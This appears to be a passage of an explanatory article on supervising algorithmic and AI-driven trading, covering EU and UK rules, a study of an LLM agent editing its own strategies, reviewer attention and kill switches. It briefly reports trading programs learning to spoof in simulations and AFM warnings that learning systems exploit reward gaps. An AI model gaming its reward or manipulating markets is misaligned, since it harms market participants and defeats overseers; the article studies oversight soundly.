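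A program with a limit of $1 million per order could still sell $500 million of shares by splitting the sale into 1,000 pieces of $500,000. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the running total. The check on the running total should also catch a program that keeps trading after it has filled the order.

The trader in charge of an algorithm and independent risk staff must both monitor it in real time, and RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. It also requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

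According to ESMA, trading is algorithmic if a computer chose the order's price, size or timing, even if a trader approved the order. These rules therefore still apply to firms whose traders approve every order, and approval adds to the automatic limits but can't replace them.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically mentions AI, but ESMA suggests retesting an algorithm after retraining it and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that currently excludes algorithmic trading.

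### What inspectors found

Britain has its own version of RTS 6. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, comply with it. All ten had adequate automatic checks on orders. At many of them, the checks ran on the firm's internal servers, so an order that failed one could not leave the firm's systems.

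Some compliance staff had a weak understanding of the checks on trading algorithms, and some lacked the technical knowledge to challenge traders effectively. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a control or who could operate a particular algorithm. In an emergency, staff would have to find that out while the algorithm was still trading.

Firms' testing also varied. Some simulated few market conditions, and some looked for misconduct mainly after trading had taken place. Checking afterwards is a poor approach for a learning system. When programs learned to spoof in simulated markets, researchers could find the problem before any real trader lost money.

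Many firms followed the good practice of keeping an inventory that described in words what each algorithm was supposed to do. This helps when objectives are unclear, because a supervisor can compare the algorithm's behaviour with the description. The formula alone may not allow such a comparison.

The findings are fairly reassuring about automatic limits, but the FCA relied on firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, and did not test the controls by submitting a bad order. It later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025) that it had asked two firms for formal attestations to make sure they made progress. ESMA was less positive after a wider European exercise in 2024, finding that most firms had built in automatic checks but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

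### An agent that rewrote its own rules

These inspections don't show what supervisors decide from day to day. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) records those decisions for one language-model agent, which ran from August 2026 on a paper account, using pretend money at live prices. A second account mirrored the operator's real holdings but never sent an order. Zhang was an author of the study and the system's only operator.

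The system worked as follows:

1. Each strategy was a text file. It contained the reason for the investment, the rules for buying and selling, a setting for whether trades needed approval, and a status that showed whether the strategy was active.
2. During market hours, ordinary code compared the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Every order also had to pass limits that the agent couldn't change.
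3. Each night, a language model reviewed the day and could propose new reasons or rules. It had no means of placing orders, and it couldn't change a strategy's approval setting or status.
4. Before a change took effect, code checked that nobody had edited the file since the proposal, that the version number had increased, and that the approval setting and status were the same as before.

From 11 to 27 August, the operator also had to approve every nightly proposal. From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, nightly proposals took effect automatically if they passed the code's checks. Changes that the operator discussed with the agent in a chat still needed approval.

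| | Nightly proposals, with approval | Nightly proposals, without approval | Chat proposals, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Operator rejected | 2 | – | 1 |
| Newer proposal replaced it | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Code rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last two columns cover the same five weeks.)

#### Four approvals and two vetoes

The median time between a nightly proposal and the operator's decision was 8.8 hours. The shortest wait was 11 minutes and the longest, over a weekend, was 80.7 hours. Automatic changes took effect within about two minutes. The wait for approval hardly matters for a strategy meant to last months.

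The first proposal corrected a serious mistake in an Nvidia strategy, which was supposed to stop buying once the shares reached a certain proportion of the portfolio. The file gave the limit as 12, meaning 12%, but the system measured proportions as decimals, so the limit should have been written as 0.12. The condition "less than 12" was therefore always true, and the limit could never stop a purchase. The software agent found the error and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved.

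Both vetoes followed the same pattern. The agent had planned to buy shares in Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC if their prices dropped, but the prices rose, and it proposed buying some near the current price. The operator refused, believing that chip companies go through cycles and that the prices would come back down.

The operator's belief appeared nowhere in the agent's files, so the vetoes added something that the code's checks could not. But that belief was a competing forecast, not a better understanding of the account's purpose. Research comparing experts with formulas gives little reason to trust such forecasts over a model's, though it doesn't show that this agent forecast well either. Zhang reports no returns, so the study can't show whether either veto made or saved money. Zhang recorded the explanation on 12 September, more than two weeks after the second veto.

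#### Fifty-six changes without approval

Once approval ended, the agent changed 20 strategies. When it changed the prices at which strategies would sell, it tightened four stops and loosened five, so it was not simply relaxing its own restrictions.

The agent also added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them through the chat. The operator was therefore still reviewing rules, but the removals came a median of eight days after the rules were added, long enough for the code to have checked an active rule dozens of times.

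The figure of 11 overstates how often the operator disagreed with the agent. Four of the removals involved one rule for exiting options, which the agent had added to four strategies on the same night and the operator removed from all four on the same day. Removing a rule also doesn't prove that it was bad, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy. No one reversed any of the agent's edits to the conditions of existing rules.

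As a further safeguard, if the account fell too far from its peak, nightly changes would need approval again until a person reset the system. The account never fell that far, so the safeguard remains untested.

#### Faults that passed every check

Six faults appeared while the system was running. Code detected or contained three of them, including a price feed that supplied an invalid number. The operator found the other three:

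- All four live strategies had the status "draft", so the code was not monitoring them. Their stop-losses were off for days, while every page on the screen looked normal.
- The screen showed the time when the system sent an order as if it were the time of the trade. This misled the operator for 17 hours.
- The broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded trades that had never happened and used up five rules that were meant to trigger only once.

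The operator noticed the phantom trades by reading the system's journal. All of these faults arose because the screen or the records didn't match what was happening, and a person who trusted them would have approved orders on false information. None came from a badly stated goal or too little market data. Zhang's remedies included a permanent "not monitored" label and an error whenever a broker's reply lacks an order number.

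The study is good evidence that such faults occur and that a person can catch some that code misses, but it provides no evidence that approval makes trading safer or more profitable. It covers seven and a half weeks, the two arrangements ran one after the other in different markets, and only 12 share orders went through the approval queue. An operator with real money at risk might have been more careful or interfered more. Zhang accepts these limits and doesn't rank the two arrangements.

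### When approval becomes a habit

AllPath's operator made 72 decisions on proposed changes and share orders, and 68 (94%) were approvals. A high rate is not surprising, since many of the chat proposals presumably began with the operator's own requests. But someone who approved everything without reading it would have made the same decision in all but four cases.

Approval rates are a poor measure of reviewers' attention when a system is usually right. Suppose 2 proposals in 100 are harmful, a careful reviewer catches 80% of those, a bored one catches 20%, and neither rejects a good proposal. Out of 100 proposals, the careful reviewer approves 98.4 on average and the bored one 99.6. A manager would need several hundred decisions to tell them apart, and by then the bored one would have let several harmful changes through.

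The experiments on automation bias, in which people grew less vigilant, weren't about trading. The evidence from finance is mostly individual cases, such as the Citigroup trader who closed a genuine warning in 2020 because similar ones appeared so often. The FCA found that at some firms a few people had to handle a large volume of misconduct alerts. That is evidence of overwork rather than boredom, though either can lead someone to close an alert without reading it.

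A firm could measure reviewers' attention directly by adding fake orders with obvious price errors to the approval queue. A reviewer who approves 12 out of 20 of them is missing obvious errors, which years of approval rates might not reveal. The firm would need a separate block to keep the fake orders out of the market.

Regulators and firms have tried to make careless approval harder. ESMA recommends that traders should have to take an active step, such as retyping the order, to dismiss a soft block. Some firms in the FCA's review had a second person recheck a random sample of closed alerts. AllPath's approval screen showed how far the price had moved since the agent proposed the order. These measures are sensible, but ESMA, the FCA and Zhang did not measure how many more mistakes people caught as a result.

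### The disagreement over a human in the loop

Financial regulators agree that firms remain responsible for their systems, but they describe the human role differently. Dominic Holland, the FCA's director of market oversight, called a human in the loop "essential" in his November 2025 speech *Composing the future* (Holland, 2025). His reason was that a machine seeking profit may not recognise behaviour that an analyst would know is deceptive.

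In April 2026, the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, similarly asked for "visible human oversight" and clear responsibilities in *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (AFM, 2026).

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, sounded more sceptical in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to central bankers in June. She said that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance might be necessary.

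The disagreement is narrower than these phrases suggest. The AFM lets firms decide where to use AI, what limits to set and how to intervene. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes human oversight as a check that models are ethical, serve their intended purpose and don't act on distorted information. People can do this through testing and review, without approving each trade. Holland's argument also fits review better than approval, because an analyst recognises spoofing from a series of orders and might see nothing wrong with any single order.

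The AFM is more specific about objectives, warning that a learning system may exploit gaps in its reward, that adding a rule against misconduct may not fully prevent this, and that later training can weaken the rule. It therefore wants firms to show that their safeguards still work after retraining, and to keep records of every model version, change of objective and human intervention. Researchers would also need the intervention records to judge human supervision fairly.

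Breeden also considered the whole market, where agents may all react alike even if each is well supervised. Breeden suggested that simulations with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether to build public goals into agents' objective functions, and whether markets need something like a kill switch that limits or stops trading everywhere, but did not propose either measure. The AFM similarly asks whether authorities need further powers when interactions between models disrupt a market.

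#### The international toolkit

On 25 May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate the world's main securities markets, published a toolkit for supervising AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding and non-prescriptive. The toolkit gives supervisors questions to ask firms about governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting.

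The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human involvement, according to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Human in control | Makes every decision |
| Human in the loop | Approves the AI's actions at each stage |
| Human on the loop | Monitors the AI and can step in |
| Human out of the loop | Does not review its actions in real time |

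Under these definitions, Breeden's remark means that the second level cannot apply to every action, but it leaves the third open. AllPath's nightly changes moved from the second level towards the fourth when approval ended, because the operator reviewed many of them days later. A system can operate at several levels at once, so supervisors have reason to ask about each task separately.

ipushpull, which sells software for adjusting how much autonomy an AI system has, writes that no large financial institution leaves agents without human review on live trading risk. That is consistent with the surveys of AI adoption, but it's a seller's impression and not a count.

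The toolkit is not entirely independent of the Dutch view. Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* reports that Hanzo van Beusekom chairs the IOSCO task force responsible for AI and also sits on the AFM's executive board.

### When stopping does harm

A kill switch cancels a program's open orders and prevents new ones. It leaves existing positions in place, so somebody still has to manage them.

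Take the bank that has sold call options on 100,000 shares and holds 50,000 of the shares as a hedge. Suppose the option's delta, and so the proportion of shares the bank should hold, rises by 0.05 for every dollar the share price rises. Leaving out trading costs and the option's loss of value over time, a price change costs the bank about

½ × 0.05 × (price change)² × 100,000

if it doesn't adjust the hedge along the way. A $1 rise costs $2,500. If the price rises by $4 and the program adjusts after each dollar, the total is 4 × $2,500 = $10,000. If somebody has stopped the program, the same rise costs ½ × 0.05 × 16 × 100,000 = $40,000. A fall of $4 costs the same, so the bank can't hope that the price will move in its favour.

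Stopping this program when nothing is wrong with it could therefore cost $30,000. In general, stopping makes sense when

probability of a fault > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + loss avoided by a justified one)

If a fault would lose $10 million, about what Knight's lost every minute, the threshold is $30,000 ÷ $10,030,000, or 0.3%, so staff should stop the program even on a slight suspicion. If the fault would only waste $10,000 on unnecessary trades, the threshold is 75%, so they should investigate first. Few people could work this out during an emergency, which is a good reason to write down beforehand when to stop each program and who will take over its hedges.

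#### Stopping part of a system

AllPath ran into a version of this problem by accident. After selling some shares, it tried 18 times to close a related option position and failed each time because a piece of outside software had disappeared. The option stayed open for two and a half hours after the sale. No real money was at stake, but a real fund would have carried an unintended risk.

A firm can reduce such harm by stopping only what is dangerous. AllPath's limits on order value never blocked orders to close an option position, because leaving the owner unable to exit a position is also dangerous. ESMA notes that an alert may justify stopping one algorithm in one market or for one client, without shutting down everything.

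An exemption for closing trades depends on accurate records, however. If a system's records show 1,000 shares but the purchase never went through, a sale to "close" the position creates a new bet that the price will fall. Phantom trades like AllPath's could cause this, so a firm should confirm its holdings with the broker before relying on such an exemption.

#### Stopping a whole market

Other market makers can usually replace one that withdraws, but if many withdraw together, people who need to sell may find no buyers, as happened in the flash crash of 2010. The AFM expects that AI could help market makers keep quoting in volatile periods when human traders would have withdrawn. A kill switch that stopped those programs during a panic could remove buyers when they were most needed.

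The 2010 flash crash provides the best argument for briefly halting trading for everyone, since the five-second pause in E-mini futures probably helped. A halt that also covered individual shares would protect more of the market, but anyone who needed to adjust a hedge would have to wait.

A kill switch that stops only AI systems would be difficult to build because somebody would first have to identify them. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception now, so stopping every algorithm would stop most of the market. The AFM suggests making a named person or company responsible for each agent that can send orders, which would at least let an exchange know whom to contact.

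To use a kill switch, authorities would have to recognise a faulty model within minutes. In IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), only a few authorities reported having tools to monitor trading in real time. Exchanges already see every order they receive and pause trading automatically, so for now they are better placed than most regulators to operate one.
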